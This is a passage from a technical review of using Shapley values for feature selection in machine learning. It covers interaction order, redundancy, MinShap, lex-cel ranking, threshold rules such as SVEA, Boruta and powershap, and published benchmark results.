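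The measurements are compatible with a few dominant interactions followed by a long tail, although these results seem to conflict with those of Fumagalli and colleagues, who describe the interactions of deep networks as dense and long-tailed. Both groups studied DistilBERT on film reviews, but the reviews differed in length (14 words against several hundred), as did the standard for a good approximation. A surrogate that explains 90% of the variation in a model's output can omit thousands of small interactions, which may still matter to someone who wants accurate scores. Butler and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the networks behind language models, have sparse and low-degree spectra.

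### Why performance games can differ

Dependence between features is a further source of interactions in a feature-selection game. Herren and colleagues note that dividends match the interaction effects of functional ANOVA, a standard statistical way of splitting a function into parts, only when the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg give the example of $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The pair's dividend is zero with marginal filling-in but $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$ with conditional filling-in, even though the model is additive.

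Retraining can create interactions of any order in the same way, as the earlier example of five copies showed. To see how the error changes with the cut-off, take $k$ identical copies of one useful feature, and scale the performance so that $v$ is 1 for every non-empty coalition and 0 for the empty one. If the empty coalition were also worth 1, the alternating signs in the definition of a dividend would cancel. Since it is worth 0, one term is missing from the sum, which leaves

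$$m(T)=0-(-1)^{|T|}=(-1)^{|T|+1}.$$

Every non-empty set therefore has a dividend of +1 or −1. The Shapley value of each copy is $1/k$, by symmetry and efficiency. If we drop all dividends above order $q$, the score becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{q}\binom{k-1}{j-1}\frac{(-1)^{j+1}}{j}=\frac{1-(-1)^q\binom{k-1}{q}}{k}.$$

For five copies and $q=2$ this is (1 − 6)/5 = −1, but the true value is 0.2. With ten copies, raising the limit increases the error until half the orders are included.

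Real tables contain more near-copies than exact ones, so it is worth checking a milder case. Let each of five features equal the target plus independent noise of the same variance, which gives any two of them a correlation of 0.5. A linear regression on $j$ of them explains $j/(j+1)$ of the target's variance, and the dividend of a set of $j$ features works out as $(-1)^{j+1}/(j+1)$. The dividends shrink only from 1/2 for a single feature to 1/6 for all five. The table shows the score of one feature in each case:

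| Highest order kept | Five copies | Ten copies | Five features with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1 | −3.5 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | −12.5 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 12.7 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

Even at a correlation of 0.5, keeping only single features and pairs gives a useful feature a negative score. The regression is purely additive, so its prediction game has no interactions when absent features are filled in from their marginal distributions. Its retraining game has all 31, so we can learn little about interactions in the retraining game by measuring them in the prediction game.

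Fitting a surrogate avoids most of this problem. As the previous section showed, a second-order fit over all coalitions gives each of the five copies 0.2. This case is easy because the fit treats identical features alike and its scores must add up to 1. When the fit uses only a sample of coalitions, its accuracy depends on how well single features and pairs can describe the game. With all 32 coalitions weighted equally, the best second-order surrogate explains 93% of the variance in the game with correlations of 0.5, but only 48% in the game with exact copies. Moderate redundancy therefore still allows a low-order fit, even though it rules out truncating the dividends.

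There is little direct evidence on retraining games. The tests by Pelegrina and colleagues cover only two small tables. Butler and colleagues studied a retraining game in which the players are training images instead of features. A coalition's value is how clearly a network trained on its images classifies a particular test image. They found redundancy between very similar images and synergy between images of different classes, but they do not report how many interactions occurred at each order.

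They also applied ProxySPEX to an accuracy game without retraining. The players were the attention heads of a language model (components that pass information between words), and the value was the model's accuracy on history questions with the heads outside the coalition switched off. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers. Choosing which heads to remove based on interactions left the model more accurate than choosing based on separate scores for each head. Interactions therefore mattered for this selection problem, though it involved attention heads rather than columns of a table.

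### Parity

Copies produce interactions of every order, whereas a parity game has an interaction only at the highest order. Suppose the features are $k$ fair coin flips and the target is whether the number of heads is even. Knowing any $k-1$ of the flips gives no information about the target, but knowing all $k$ determines it. Only the full set has a non-zero dividend, so each coin's Shapley value is $v(N)/k$.

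This game has only one nonzero dividend, but it is of the highest order, so the low-order assumption fails completely. Any method that drops that order gives every coin a score of zero, as does the size-limited value if its coalitions never include all $k$ coins.

Sampling can still find the interaction, but how easily depends on how the coalitions are chosen. Suppose ten of the features are such coins and the others are irrelevant. If every coalition is equally likely, one in 1,024 contains all ten coins. If every coalition size is equally likely, as in LeverageSHAP, one in 11 does. The learning algorithm must also be able to detect the pattern. A decision tree that chooses one split at a time may miss it, because the first split provides no guidance, and then even $v(N)$ is close to zero.

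Bordt and von Luxburg used a continuous version, a checkerboard in several dimensions, to test how well they could measure interaction order. When they averaged over too few rows to fill in the missing features, the estimates showed lower-order interactions that did not exist. These disappeared with enough rows for a three-dimensional board, but for a seven-dimensional one the true interaction was detectable but still imprecise with a million rows. The nearest-neighbour classifier showed the same kind of error with 500 rows, but 5,000 gave nearly the same overall results as all 133,549.

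### Checks on a particular table

An analyst can test these assumptions on their own data. The dividend of a set depends only on coalitions inside that set, so with eight features, 256 trained models are enough to compute all their dividends and the exact Shapley values of the eight-feature game. The analyst can then run the intended approximation on the same game and compare the results. The eight should include the most strongly correlated features, since those are the most likely to violate the assumptions.

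Dividends should be interpreted with caution, because they amplify noise in the measured performance more at higher orders. If each coalition value has an independent error of one percentage point, the dividend of a pair has a standard error of 2 points, that of five features 5.7 points, and that of ten features 32 points. A noisy game can therefore seem to have large high-order interactions. Kang and colleagues preferred Fourier coefficients because these coefficients do not amplify noise in this way.

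On the full table, the analyst can fit surrogates of two orders to the same coalitions and see whether the scores change. With paired sampling, the comparison should be between orders one and three, because orders one and two always give the same scores.

A larger surrogate always fits the coalitions used to train it at least as well, so a fair test of fit needs coalitions that the surrogate has not seen. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 per input and Butler and colleagues 1,000, but if the model must be retrained for each coalition, even 100 may be a lot. It is better to draw the test coalitions so that all sizes are equally likely. If the table contains five exact copies of a feature, adding a copy helps only in coalitions that have none of the five. These are one in 32 coalitions when every coalition is equally likely, but one in six when every size is equally likely.

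A surrogate can fit unseen coalitions poorly and still give good Shapley values. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part of the game, which is determined by the differences between each coalition's value and its complement's, so the more relevant test is whether the surrogate predicts those differences. Some of the remaining error will be noise from training and testing. Retraining the model on a few of the same coalitions, with new random seeds and data splits, gives a rough estimate of how much.

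## Do the features with the highest Shapley values form the best subset?

Suppose that an analyst had the exact Shapley value of every feature. The obvious way to select features would be to keep those with the highest scores. In the four-feature example, where A and B overlap and C and D are useful only together, this works for one or two features but not for three:

| Features kept | Best subset | Points | Highest Shapley values | Points |
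|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | A | 10 |
| 2 | A, B | 12 | A, B | 12 |
| 3 | A, C, D | 16 | A, B, C | 12 |

No other fixed ranking gives the best subset of every size either. The best pair is A and B, but the best three features are C, D and either A or B, so a ranking that starts with the best pair gets the best three wrong. An algorithm that rescores features after each choice, such as the Contribution-Selection Algorithm, has the same limit if it adds one feature at a time and never removes any.

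The rest of the problem is specific to the Shapley value. Ranking picks the subset $S$ with the largest total score, and dividends show how that total differs from the subset's value:

$$v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=-\sum_{T\not\subseteq S}\frac{|T\cap S|}{|T|}\,m(T).$$

The scores include a share of every interaction with features outside $S$, although those interactions don't affect a model that uses only $S$. The scores of A, B and C add up to 15, but 3 of those points are C's share of its interaction with the missing D. The scores of A, C and D add up to only 12, because A's overlap with B, which is not in the subset, lowers A's score by 4. If no features interact, the right-hand side is zero and ranking selects the best subset of every size.

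### How the axioms work against selection

Dividing credit fairly is a different task from selecting features, and Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that the axioms of fair division can work against selection.

**Efficiency** requires the scores to add up to the total performance. In one of their examples, three passengers would pay 3, 7 and 10 for separate taxis, and a shared taxi costs as much as its longest ride. The Shapley shares are 1, 3 and 6, which is a fair way to split the bill because all three passengers use the first stretch of road. If the passengers are features and the fare is accuracy, the third feature reaches all 10 points alone, yet the other two together get credit for 4 of them.

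**Symmetry** gives exact copies the same score, so a ranking places them side by side. A good subset needs only one of them.

The **null-player axiom** guarantees a score of zero only to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. A feature that is useless once the others are present can still help small coalitions, and it gets credit for that.

Additivity lets us compute a score one dividend at a time. Together with symmetry, it implies that the overlap between A and B lowers each feature's score by 4 points. If an analyst keeps only one of the two, there is no overlap, so the deduction no longer applies.

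Another of their examples has scores of 2, 4 and 4. *Social Ranking for Feature Selection* (Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby, 2025) uses a similar game with the same scores. Features Q and R are strongly correlated, so each is worth 7 alone and the two together are still worth 7. Feature P is worth nothing alone but raises the value to 10 when it joins either or both of them. P adds 0 if it comes first, which happens in a third of all orders, and 3 otherwise, so its score is 2. Q and R split the remaining 8 equally. Selecting the two features with the highest scores gives Q and R, worth 7, although P with either of them is worth 10.

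The number of copies in the table also matters. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that adding an exact copy of one feature changes the scores of the others, even if the model makes the same predictions. They prove this for prediction games, and the same algebra applies here. With $k$ identical columns in place of Q and R, P scores $3k/(k+1)$ and the columns share the rest:

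| Identical columns | Score of P | Score of each column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

With four copies P moves to first place, although the table contains no more information than before.

One could look for axioms better suited to selection. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, note that the Shapley axioms do not apply directly to a selection method, because it returns a coalition rather than a division of credit. They find counterparts for some of the axioms. The counterpart of symmetry is that if two features make identical contributions and the best coalition contains only one, swapping them gives an equally good coalition. They find no counterpart for efficiency or additivity, and the remaining properties do not single out one method.

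### Features outside the Markov boundary

The examples so far are small games with convenient numbers. Ma and Tourani (2020) show in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* that the same thing happens with data from ordinary causal processes.

Their standard for a good subset is the Markov boundary, a smallest set of features such that, once they are known, the other features add no information about the target. If the learning algorithm can represent any relationship, and the performance measure is highest only when the predicted probabilities are right, the Markov boundary is also the smallest set with the best performance.

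In one example, three independent causes, each with variance 4, add up to the target, together with noise of variance 4. A fourth feature, Z, is the same sum with separate noise. Z does not affect the target, and the three causes make it redundant. The value is the R² of a linear regression:

| Features | R² |
|---|---|
| One cause | 0.25 |
| Two causes | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.56 |
| Z and one cause | 0.58 |
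| Z and two causes | 0.63 |
| Three causes, with or without Z | 0.75 |

Z has a Shapley value of 0.255, and each of the three causes has 0.165. Choosing the three features with the highest values therefore selects Z and two causes, which gives an R² of 0.63, whereas the three causes give 0.75. Repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring feature also fails, because the first step removes a cause. However, Z belongs in the best subset when only one or two features can be used, so its high score has some justification.

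In their other example, one feature influences two others, and the target depends almost entirely on whether those two agree. Using both direct causes gives 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Either direct cause alone gives only 52.5%, while the indirect cause alone gives about 82%. The indirect cause adds nothing once both direct causes are included, yet its Shapley value is 0.219, more than their combined 0.181.

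Ma and Tourani point out that these are proofs of possibility. They leave open how often real data behave this way.

### Credit for features that a model does not need

Reyero Lobo and colleagues turn the objection into what they call the minimal axiom, which requires a feature's score to be zero if and only if the feature is independent of the target given all the other features. SAGE with conditional filling-in violates it, as in the earlier example where an unused feature got 18% of the credit.

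They prove that the permutation test and the loss from leaving one feature out both satisfy the axiom under standard assumptions about the noise. They also say that SAGE with marginal filling-in satisfies it, but this appears to hold in only one direction. If the best model ignores a feature, its marginal score is indeed zero. The converse can fail. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and let the target and the model's output both be $x_1-0.6x_2$. With squared error, the first feature alone is worth 0.28, the second alone −0.36, and both 0.64. The score of the second is

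$$\tfrac12(-0.36)+\tfrac12(0.64-0.28)=0,$$

yet retraining without it loses 36% of the explained variance.

In two of three simulations by Fryer and colleagues, SAGE ranked the features correctly for selection, while mean absolute SHAP never did. The direction that does hold may explain this result, because SAGE software usually fills in features from their marginal distribution, which gives almost no credit to a feature the model barely uses.

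### When shared credit is right

The minimal axiom works poorly for describing which measurements carry information. If a table has readings from two thermometers in the same place, each is redundant given the other, so both must score zero, and a reader would conclude that temperature does not matter. Shapley values give each thermometer half the credit, which is a better description. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that the right choice depends on the purpose. A house's floor area and number of rooms overlap, and someone interested in unique contributions should discount both, while someone interested in predictive usefulness may not want to. They also concede that a ranking without statistical guarantees may still lead to a good small model.

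Shared credit is also more stable. When five columns are nearly identical, chance differences in the data determine which one looks indispensable, but each column's Shapley value stays close to a fifth of their combined value.

The defence has limits. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object that correlation distorts Shapley values as well; with the copies of Q, for example, each column's score falls as the number of columns rises. Verdinelli and Wasserman also question why a feature's importance in one model should depend on all the smaller models that nobody intends to use. Averaging over those models does not always improve a decision either. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, compare two tests for whether a sensor is faulty, one based on its Shapley value and the other on its value alone.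 The two tests are identical when the readings are independent and the classifier is the best possible. When two sensors are strongly correlated and one has a constant error added, the Shapley test is better if the correlation is positive and worse if it is negative.

### MinShap

A method from 2026 keeps the marginal contributions but no longer averages them. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, score a feature by its smallest marginal contribution:

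$$\phi_i^{\min}=\min_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

Their example is a chain, $X_1\to X_2\to X_3\to Y$. The first variable has variance 1, and each later one equals the one before it plus new noise of variance 1. The value of a coalition is the reduction in expected squared error. $Y$ has variance 4, and knowing $X_1$, $X_2$ or $X_3$ removes 1, 2 or 3 of it. Once $X_3$ is known, the others add nothing, and once $X_2$ is known, $X_1$ adds nothing. The table gives each variable's contribution in the six possible orders, where 1-3-2 means that $X_1$ comes first, then $X_3$, then $X_2$:

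| Order | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-3-2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2-1-3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2-3-1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-1-2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3-2-1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is the taxi game again, with fares of 1, 2 and 3. The Shapley values correctly put $X_3$ first, but they don't show that the other two features are unnecessary, whereas the minimum does.

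The theorem behind the method needs a condition called null monotonicity: if a feature adds nothing to a coalition, it also adds nothing to any larger coalition that contains it. Under this condition, and if no contribution is negative, the minimum is zero exactly when

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})=0.$$

If the minimum is zero, the feature adds nothing to some coalition, so by null monotonicity it adds nothing to the set of all other features. Conversely, if it adds nothing to that set, the minimum is zero, because that set is one of the coalitions the minimum is taken over.

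With exact values, MinShap keeps the same features as a method that leaves out each feature on its own and keeps those whose removal hurts performance. Any advantage MinShap has over that method must come from how the two behave with noisy estimates.

MinShap draws random orders, retrains along each one as permutation sampling does, and keeps a feature if its smallest contribution exceeds a threshold. It does not need to try every order, because a redundant feature contributes zero whenever it comes after all the features in a set that makes it redundant. If that set has eight members, this happens in at least a ninth of all orders, so 50 random orders have at least a 99.7% chance of including one. The number of orders can therefore grow with the number of useful features, regardless of how many useless ones the table has.

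### When the smallest contribution misleads

Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity from two assumptions about the causal graph of the variables. The first, faithfulness, is that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. The second, no reverse causation, is that the target does not influence any feature, directly or indirectly.

The derivation appears to have a gap. It considers only one way in which an additional feature could make another informative, namely if both the other feature and the target influence it. Two features can also have a common effect. Consider the graph

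$$X_1\to X_2\leftarrow X_3\to Y.$$

$X_1$ and $Y$ are independent, so $X_1$ adds nothing to the empty coalition. But $X_2$ depends on both $X_1$ and $X_3$, so someone who knows $X_2$ can use $X_1$ to work out more about $X_3$, and thus about $Y$. If $X_1$ and $X_3$ have variance 1, and $X_2=X_1+X_3$ and $Y=X_3$ each have added noise of variance 1, the reductions in squared error are as follows:

| Coalition | Value |
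|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 1/3 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 1/2 |
| Any coalition with $X_3$ | 1 |

$X_1$ adds nothing to the empty coalition but 1/6 to $X_2$. This violates null monotonicity, although the graph satisfies both assumptions.

MinShap still selects correctly here, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing once $X_3$ is present. The result also holds in general if the table contains all the variables in the graph. When the target influences no feature, only its direct causes add anything once all the other features are present, so every other feature has a minimum contribution of zero. Ma and Tourani proved that, in a faithful graph, a direct cause or effect of the target makes a positive contribution to every coalition, so the direct causes have positive minimum contributions. This argument does not require null monotonicity.

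Few real datasets contain every relevant variable. If nobody measured $X_3$, the best available subset is $X_1$ and $X_2$, worth 1/2. The minimum for $X_1$ is still zero, so MinShap drops it and keeps only $X_2$, worth 1/3. Scoring each feature by how much value is lost when it alone is left out would keep both.

The same problem arises with reverse causation, which is common in diagnosis because many features are symptoms. Suppose that colds and allergies both cause sneezing and are otherwise unrelated. An allergy alone doesn't help predict whether a patient has a cold, but if the patient is sneezing, an allergy makes a cold less likely. Allergy therefore belongs to the Markov boundary of having a cold, even though its smallest contribution is zero.

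In the four-feature example, C and D each add nothing without the other. Their minimum contributions are therefore zero, so MinShap drops them and keeps A and B, which gives 12 of the 18 points. The faithfulness assumption excludes this case, because if C and D are direct causes of the target, each must be informative alone. A target that depends only on whether two fair coins agree violates this assumption. MinShap is therefore unsuitable for finding features that work only in combination, which is one of the main reasons for looking at coalitions.

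### MinShap and leaving one feature out

Zheng and Raskutti simulated four kinds of data with 20 features, of which eight or ten mattered. They used 3,000 rows, boosted trees and 50 random orders, and repeated each simulation 100 times. They compared MinShap with leaving one feature out and with the generalised covariance measure (GCM). GCM predicts both the target and a feature from all the other features, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated.

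MinShap was more accurate than both. Leaving one out kept too many useless features, while GCM missed too many useful ones. The table shows how consistent the selections were, measured by the average share of features that two runs had in common out of all those that either selected:

| Simulated data | MinShap | Leave one out | Leave one out, with resampling | GCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly linear | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
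| Non-linear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Conditional interactions | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The column with resampling is the fairer comparison, because leaving out one feature at a time needs only 21 models for 20 features, while MinShap trains about 1,000. When Zheng and Raskutti repeated the simpler method on random halves of the data and kept the features it selected often, it became about as stable as MinShap. It was also about as accurate on three of the four kinds of data, though much slower. Most of MinShap's gain therefore seems to come from combining many noisy tests, which does not require taking a minimum over coalitions.

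The simulations also contain little of the pure synergy that MinShap misses. In the mostly linear data, for example, two features matter only through their product, but their correlation of 0.5 makes each informative alone.

MinShap does worse with few rows or many useful features. A feature must pass the test in every order, so each additional order gives noise another chance to eliminate a useful feature. With small samples, leaving one out and GCM selected features more accurately than MinShap. In a smaller simulation with neural networks, 1,000 rows and conditional interactions, MinShap's consistency was 0.57, compared with 0.94 for leaving one out. However, leaving one out also kept many useless features.

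On real data, the true set of useful features is unknown, so Zheng and Raskutti measured the prediction error of models trained on the selected features. The table gives the mean squared error, with the number of selected features in brackets:

| Data and model | MinShap | Leave one out | GCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, boosted trees | 0.4045 (4) | 0.4027 (4) | 0.4039 (6) |
| Wine quality, random forest | 0.4288 (3) | 0.4285 (3) | 0.4244 (8) |
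| House prices, boosted trees | 0.3281 (4) | 0.3262 (7) | 0.3257 (7) |
| House prices, random forest | 0.3456 (3) | 0.3204 (7) | 0.3162 (7) |
| Diabetes, boosted trees | 3,455 (2) | 3,311 (4) | 3,228 (4) |
| Diabetes, random forest | 3,708 (2) | 3,438 (2) | 3,294 (6) |

MinShap had the highest error in all six rows. The differences were negligible for wine, but with random forests its error exceeded GCM's by 9% for house prices and 13% for diabetes. It usually kept fewer features, and its selections varied less between training sets than those from leaving one out. MinShap may therefore suit someone who wants a short, repeatable list and can accept a small loss of accuracy, but for prediction alone the other two methods were better in these results.

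Leaving one feature out has its own weakness with redundancy. In a linear regression, removing feature $j$ raises the expected squared error by

$$\beta_j^2\,\operatorname{Var}(X_j\mid X_{-j}),$$

where $\beta_j$ is its coefficient and the second factor is the part of its variance that the other features do not explain. If one of them has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and the rest are unrelated to it, that factor is 19% of the feature's variance. For exact copies it is zero, so every copy looks worthless, and an analyst who deletes them all at once loses the information entirely. MinShap shares this problem, because a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the other. Deleting one feature at a time and rescoring avoids it, since the last remaining copy becomes indispensable.

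### Ranking features by the best coalitions

Gourvès and colleagues replace the Shapley value with a rule from social ranking, a field that studies how to rank individuals from a ranking of groups. The rule, called lexicographic excellence or lex-cel, works as follows:

1. Sort the coalitions by value, and put those with equal values in the same class.
2. Count how many coalitions in the best class contain each feature. A higher count means a higher rank.
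3. If two features are tied, compare their counts in the next class, and so on.

In the game with P, Q and R, the best class contains the three coalitions worth 10. P is in all three, while Q and R are in two each, so P ranks first. This ranking reverses the Shapley order, and its top two features are now a best pair.

Gourvès and colleagues prove that lex-cel is the only ranking rule with four properties. It satisfies symmetry, and it ranks one feature above another if the first is never a worse partner and sometimes a better one. It compares two features using only the order of the coalitions that contain exactly one of them, regardless of the size of those coalitions. Splitting the worst class of coalitions into finer classes never overturns a strict preference between two features. The four properties do not include additivity or efficiency.

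In the four-feature example, the best class is the full set, which contains every feature. The next class has the two coalitions worth 16, {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}. C and D are in both, so they rank above A and B. The top three features are then worth 16, the highest value for any three features, but the top two, C and D, are worth only 6. Ranking the features by leaving out one at a time gives the same order.

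The agreement has a mathematical explanation. Lex-cel requires the value of every coalition, so Gourvès and colleagues also propose an approximation that ranks features by how much the value drops when each is removed from the full set. They prove that it gives exactly the same ranking as lex-cel when adding a feature never lowers the value and no two removals leave the same value. When the value is measured performance, exact ties are rare, so the second condition usually holds. The first often fails on test data, where a useless feature can make predictions slightly worse.

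They ranked the features for each data point, held the top $k$ fixed while varying the others, and measured the prediction error. Lex-cel beat SHAP in the vast majority of cases, especially in regression tasks and for larger $k$. The approximation did slightly worse than lex-cel but still beat SHAP. These experiments tested explanations for individual predictions and did not retrain the model on the selected features, so they give only indirect evidence about which features to keep for a whole dataset.

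## How is the cut-off chosen, and how well do the selectors work?

To turn a ranking of features into a selection, the analyst must choose a cut-off. Selectors keep a fixed number of top-ranked features, those scoring above a fixed threshold, or those scoring higher than random noise.

### Keeping the top k

Keeping the top $k$ features controls only the size of the model. With $k = 10$, the rule keeps five useless features if only five are informative, and drops forty informative ones if there are fifty.

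Madakkatel and Hyppönen (2024), in *LLpowershap*, tested a version that keeps the top 3% of features. It did well on Madelon, an artificial dataset in which 20 of the 500 features are useful. It did poorly on Gina (handwritten digits), where it kept only 23 of 784 features, and on Scene (photographs), where it kept only 8 of 294. Keeping a fixed number of features makes most sense when only that many can be measured, for example when a clinician can order only five tests.

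### Keeping scores above a threshold

A cut-off at zero needs no tuning. But if a coalition's value is its fit to the training data, useless features usually get small positive scores, so the cut-off removes very few features. Tripathi and colleagues therefore shift the scores before cutting at zero, in a method they call SVEA (Shapley value based error apportioning).

They train linear classifiers and measure the hinge loss, which is zero for a row classified correctly with some margin and grows in proportion to the shortfall otherwise. Let $c$ be the average training loss of the best constant guess, and let $v(S)$ be the reduction in that loss from using the features in $S$. Each of the $n$ features starts with an equal share of $c$ and subtracts its Shapley value:

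$$e_i=\frac{c}{n}-\phi_i.$$

These amounts add up to the training loss of the full model. SVEA keeps the features with a negative $e_i$, which are those with a Shapley value above $c/n$.

This threshold can fail badly. The Titanic data has three features for predicting who survived, and one accounts for nearly all of the total Shapley value (0.196 of 0.198). About 32% of the people survived, which makes $c$ about 0.65 and the threshold 0.215, so SVEA selects nothing. Adding three constant columns, which cannot change any prediction, would halve the threshold and get the feature selected.

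No feature passed on 6 of the 14 datasets that Tripathi and colleagues examined. They interpret this as a sign that all the features are important, which is clearly wrong for the Titanic. For five of the other datasets they report the accuracy of a linear support vector machine:

| Dataset | Features | Kept | Accuracy with all | Accuracy with those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
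| Pima diabetes | 8 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Magic | 10 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Heart | 13 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| IJCNN | 22 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The selections contain very few features and lower accuracy by one to six points. The IJCNN result means little, because about 90% of the dataset's rows belong to one class and always guessing that class does equally well.

One baseline was recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly removes the weakest feature and uses cross-validation to decide when to stop. On Heart it kept ten features and reached the same accuracy as SVEA did with three. On Pima it kept five and reached 77.1%, compared with 76.6% for SVEA with one. The other baseline was ReliefF, a filter that compares each row with its nearest neighbours. When all three methods used the same number of features, most tests showed no significant difference between them. Tripathi and colleagues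 do not report running times.

They also compute intervals for larger tables. They split the training rows into separate samples of $6n$ rows, compute $e_i$ in each, and average the results in groups of 30. The spread of the group averages gives a 95% interval, and a feature passes if its whole interval is below zero. One group needs $180n$ rows, so the Heart table would need 2,340 rows but has only 270. The intervals also describe models trained on only $6n$ rows, which fit chance patterns more closely, so even a narrow interval may be centred on the wrong value for the full table.

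### Comparing features with noise

Boruta, a selector originally built for random forests, uses noise to set the threshold. *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) describes its steps:

1. Add a shuffled copy of every column. The copy has the same values but no relation to the target.
2. Train a model and compute the importance of every column.
3. Give a hit to each original feature that beats the best shuffled copy.
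4. Repeat with new shuffles. Keep a feature once its share of hits is significantly above one half, and drop it once the share is significantly below.

BorutaShap is the Boruta procedure with SHAP values as the measure of importance. If each round were a fair coin flip, a feature would get 16 or more hits in 20 rounds only 0.6% of the time.

*Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) instead adds a single column of random numbers. Each round trains a model on 80% of the rows and computes every feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the rest. After ten rounds, a feature's p-value is the share of rounds in which it scored below the random column's average. Powershap keeps features with a p-value under 0.01, so after ten rounds it keeps only those that never scored below that average. It then estimates how many rounds it needs for a statistical power of 99%, and runs more if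 necessary.

Verhaeghe and colleagues acknowledge that these p-values are too small, but accept them to save time. The standard formula adds one to both the number of losses and the number of rounds, so no losses in ten rounds gives a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. Getting below 0.01 would take at least 100 rounds.

Both methods filter out the randomness of shuffling and training. They are less able to filter out chance patterns in the data, because every round uses the same table. A useless column that happens to correlate with the target throughout the table can repeatedly score above the noise, and more rounds only strengthen the apparent evidence that it is useful.

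They do not remove redundant features either, since a copy of a useful column can score higher than noise. Zheng and Raskutti designed MinShap to remove such features. Verhaeghe and colleagues suggest running backward elimination after powershap.

LLpowershap, a variant of powershap, scores features by how much they reduce the loss on unseen rows, rather than by mean absolute SHAP, which ignores the target. It compares these scores with that of the best of five noise columns.

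### How powershap performed

Verhaeghe and colleagues used CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, on five datasets. Each table cell gives the number of features kept and the running time in seconds on a laptop. Shapicant is a SHAP-based method that shuffles the target instead of the features. Forward selection is the greedy search described earlier, and the F-test tests each feature separately for a linear relation to the target.

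| Dataset (features) | Powershap | BorutaShap | Shapicant | Forward selection | F-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon (500) | 22 (132) | 10 (186) | 30 (632) | 8 (10,483) | 18 (<1) |
| Gina (784) | 105 (184) | 37 (299) | 106 (812) | 26 (68,845) | 405 (<1) |
| Scene (294) | 36 (115) | 14 (220) | 56 (749) | 15 (12,496) | 220 (<1) |
| CT location (384) | 123 (459) | 162 (543) | 74 (1,553) | 75 (56,879) | 350 (<1) |
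| Appliances (30) | 24 (34) | 24 (48) | 10 (134) | 13 (1,913) | 20 (<1) |

Powershap was the fastest of the methods that train models. Verhaeghe and colleagues show accuracy only in charts, but they report that powershap consistently matched or beat the other selectors. On the Gina test set, though, using all the features worked at least as well.

They also simulated tables with 5,000 rows. Powershap found nearly all the informative features in most settings, but only about 170 of the 450 in a table with 500 columns. Removing the selected features and running it again until it found no more raised this to about 330. The repeated runs took as long as shapicant, the slowest method in the simulation.

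Madakkatel and Hyppönen repeated the simulations with XGBoost. With 500 columns, powershap kept 3.9 useless features on average, LLpowershap 0.9 and BorutaShap 0.04. BorutaShap's strictness also makes it miss more informative features. When 250 columns were informative, it found 66, compared with 214 for powershap and 201 for LLpowershap.

Madakkatel and Hyppönen have a stake in the results for powershap, but other people proposed BorutaShap and the two filters they tested. With 50 informative columns out of 500, BorutaShap found 34, while the F-test and the chi-squared test each found 28. With 250 informative columns, the filters found 147 and 165, more than twice as many as BorutaShap. BorutaShap's comparison with the best shuffled copy therefore seems to suit tables with few useful features. These simulated problems are fairly easy, so real data could give different results.

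### Strategic Inputs

In *Strategic Inputs*, Zhao, Liu and Parilina (2025) aim to reduce the computation needed for both scoring and training. They train a network briefly on a sample of rows, then score the features with ShapG, which lets each feature join only coalitions of its neighbours on a graph. To remove a feature, they replace it with a typical value such as its mean, without retraining the network. For large tables, they score on a smaller set of rows drawn evenly from clusters. The final network uses the top 80% of features.

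They compared ShapG with the permutation test on ten datasets with 8 to 136 features, using four kinds of network and three random seeds. The table shows the average change relative to using all the features:

| Method | Accuracy (classification) | R² (regression) | Training time (classification) | Training time (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapG | −3.5% | −9.0% | −8.7% | −18.9% |
| Permutation test | −3.7% | −1.4% | −5.1% | −4.2% |

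On regression, dropping features by ShapG score lowered R² over six times as much as dropping the same number by permutation test. This may be because ShapG's graph links features by similarity, which is a poor guide to whether they interact. Training time fell only modestly, and for some networks it rose. Zhao and colleagues did not test dropping 20% of the features at random, so the results do not show how much either score helped.

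### A benchmark by outsiders

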